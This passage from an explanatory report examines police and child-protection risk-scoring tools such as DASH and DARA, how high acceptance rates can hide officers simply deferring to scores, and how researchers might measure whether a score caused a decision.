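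In *Risk pathways and our position on DASH*, the domestic abuse charity SafeLives defends the tool's design. It argues that DASH is meant to support professional judgement and that other agencies can refer a case for joint action even if the victim's answers fall short of a numerical threshold. A woman who answers "no" to most questions because her partner is in the next room can therefore still be referred.

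In a 2019 study of a large English police force, Turner, Medina and Brown found that officers' grades were little better than chance at predicting further abuse. Statistical models that used the same answers predicted it only modestly better. Replacing the officers' grades with computed ones would therefore have helped a little, but the answers contained limited information about future abuse.

Part of the problem may be how officers get the answers. Ngozi Fulani, who runs a charity for victims of African and Caribbean heritage, told The Star (*Exclusive-Britain reassesses 'flawed' domestic abuse risk tool*, 2025) that mistrust of the police may make DASH ineffective for many of the women her charity supports. If a woman doesn't trust the officer enough to mention that her partner has tried to strangle her, neither a formula nor an expert who reads the form can take it into account.

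In November 2022, the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, announced a replacement, the Domestic Abuse Risk Assessment (DARA), which puts more emphasis on coercive and controlling behaviour. The College's *Police better equipped to spot controlling behaviour* (2022) reports that a pilot produced a 38% increase in the proportion of officers who reached the same decision about risk as a domestic abuse expert.

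That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of officers agreed with the expert beforehand. If 50% did, the share rose to 69%, but if only 20% did, it rose to less than 28%. The pilot measured agreement with an expert, which isn't the same as predicting abuse.

Police forces had not finished replacing DASH, according to the most recent public accounts. A BBC information request, cited in Birmingham City University's *Expert warns DASH questionnaire only offers 'snapshot' of risks*, found that more than half of forces still used it. Jess Phillips, the safeguarding minister, said that DASH "doesn't work", according to The Week's *Dash*, and by August 2025 the government was reassessing it. The National Police Chiefs' Council's statement *Police use of domestic abuse risk assessment tools* describes DASH and its replacement as options that officers use alongside their training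 and judgement.

The questions a victim is asked may therefore depend on where she lives, and her risk grade may still depend on who in the force answers the call. Even if every police officer used DARA, agencies wouldn't share one standard. SafeLives points out that DARA is only for the police and doesn't cover some forms of abuse, such as honour-based violence. Other agencies would still need DASH or something like it, so a police officer and a support worker could assess the same woman with different questions.

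SafeLives also argued, in an earlier response to the College's work, that no tool will achieve much without intensive training to change officers' culture, competence and motivation. At that point, 10 of the 43 forces had adopted the training programme it recommended. Nobody seems to have published a comparison that separates the effect of the new questions from that of the training.

### What a high acceptance rate can hide

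Officers who accept 95% of a system's scores, like the benefits officer who accepted all 500 recommendations, may be judging each case or merely approving the output. An agency can learn more about whether they are judging cases if officers record their own view before they see the score. The following example compares two imaginary police forces with 1,000 cases each.

| | Force A | Force B |
|---|---|---|
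| Officer's first view matches the score | 940 | 700 |
| Officer's first view differs | 60 | 300 |
| Of these, officer switches to the score | 10 | 250 |
| Final decisions that match the score | 950 | 950 |

Both forces accept 95% of scores, but when officers disagree with a score, they defer to it in one case out of six in Force A and five out of six in Force B. Force B's officers may be right to defer if the tool predicts better than they do, but Force A's officers are a much better safeguard against a faulty score.

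Douglas County's teams already worked in roughly this way, reaching a provisional view before they opened the score. They resembled an extreme version of Force A, except that their first view often disagreed with the tool. The step would be easy to add elsewhere, but an officer who knows that a supervisor will compare the two answers might start guessing the score instead of judging the case. Caseworkers in Douglas County sometimes made a game of guessing the score.

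Another way to test whether officers use their judgement is to show them some wrong scores. A fault in Allegheny's tool did this by accident. An agency could do it deliberately and safely in training, using old cases and mixing a few false scores with correct ones. If officers accept 95% of the correct scores but only 40% of the false ones, they are using their judgement, but not if they accept 95% of both. Some of the false scores should be too high, because officers who fear blame may object only to those that are too low.

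Spain's rule makes an acceptance rate even harder to interpret. An officer who thinks a woman's risk level is too high can't lower it, so the system records the officer as accepting it. A computed level of "extreme" will always have a 100% acceptance rate, because there is no higher level to choose.

Officials can also change the result before the software calculates anything, as the Catalan prison staff did when they "compensated". For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people who work on American pretrial cases and observed practice in eight jurisdictions. Virginia's form asks whether the defendant works at least 20 hours a week. One officer said he counted undeclared work, because he thought the question was about how people spend their time, not whether they pay taxes. A colleague who wanted proof of employment would give the same defendant a higher risk score, and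 the records would not show either officer as departing from the tool.

Written case notes can reveal some of this. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* compared scores from the Washington Assessment of Risk Model, a child protection tool that more than 30 states have adopted, with the notes of caseworkers who used it, and found significant discrepancies in the family risk they described. An auditor who finds a low score alongside three pages of notes about a caseworker's concerns has good reason to ask the caseworker about the discrepancy, whatever the acceptance rate.

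The distinction also matters to developers. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) explores how a tool could learn from decisions on which experts reliably agree, and tests the idea on child abuse hotline decisions. This will improve the tool if the experts agree because they all know something useful, but it will reproduce the existing tool's mistakes if they agree because they all follow its score, as Force B's officers mostly do.

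### Whether the score caused the decision

Interviews and audits are good at revealing misunderstandings, workarounds and pressures that acceptance rates don't show, but they are much weaker evidence of what caused a decision. A screener who says the score never influences her may be wrong. The participants in Green and Chen's experiment seem not to have noticed that their decisions had changed. Transcripts recorded during meetings are better evidence than memories, but a caseworker can be influenced by a score without mentioning it.

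Comparisons between agencies and over time have the same weakness here as in the courts, because several things can differ at once. If Spain records fewer repeat attacks after June 2025, the cause could be the ban on lowering scores, the new software or the revised rules on closing cases. An official review of a single death has no comparison cases, so it can establish that officers made no further enquiries, but not how often officers elsewhere did the same and no harm followed.

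Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied a large American county where, because of a technical limitation, screening teams could see a risk score in morning sessions but not in afternoon ones. This allowed a fair comparison, which is a clear improvement on asking staff what influenced them. The study used about 130,000 records of children and other people named in reports from 2020 to 2023. An independent check would be worthwhile because Vaithianathan helped to develop the Allegheny tool.

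Suppose that before the tool arrived, morning teams investigated 50% of reports and afternoon teams 46%. Afterwards, both investigate 47%. The morning rate fell by 3 points and the afternoon rate rose by 1, so the estimated effect of the score is a fall of 4 points. As in Albright's study of Kentucky, a change that affected everyone equally drops out of the calculation. The estimate would still be wrong if staff began saving their hardest reports for the morning to get a score, because the morning teams would then have different cases.
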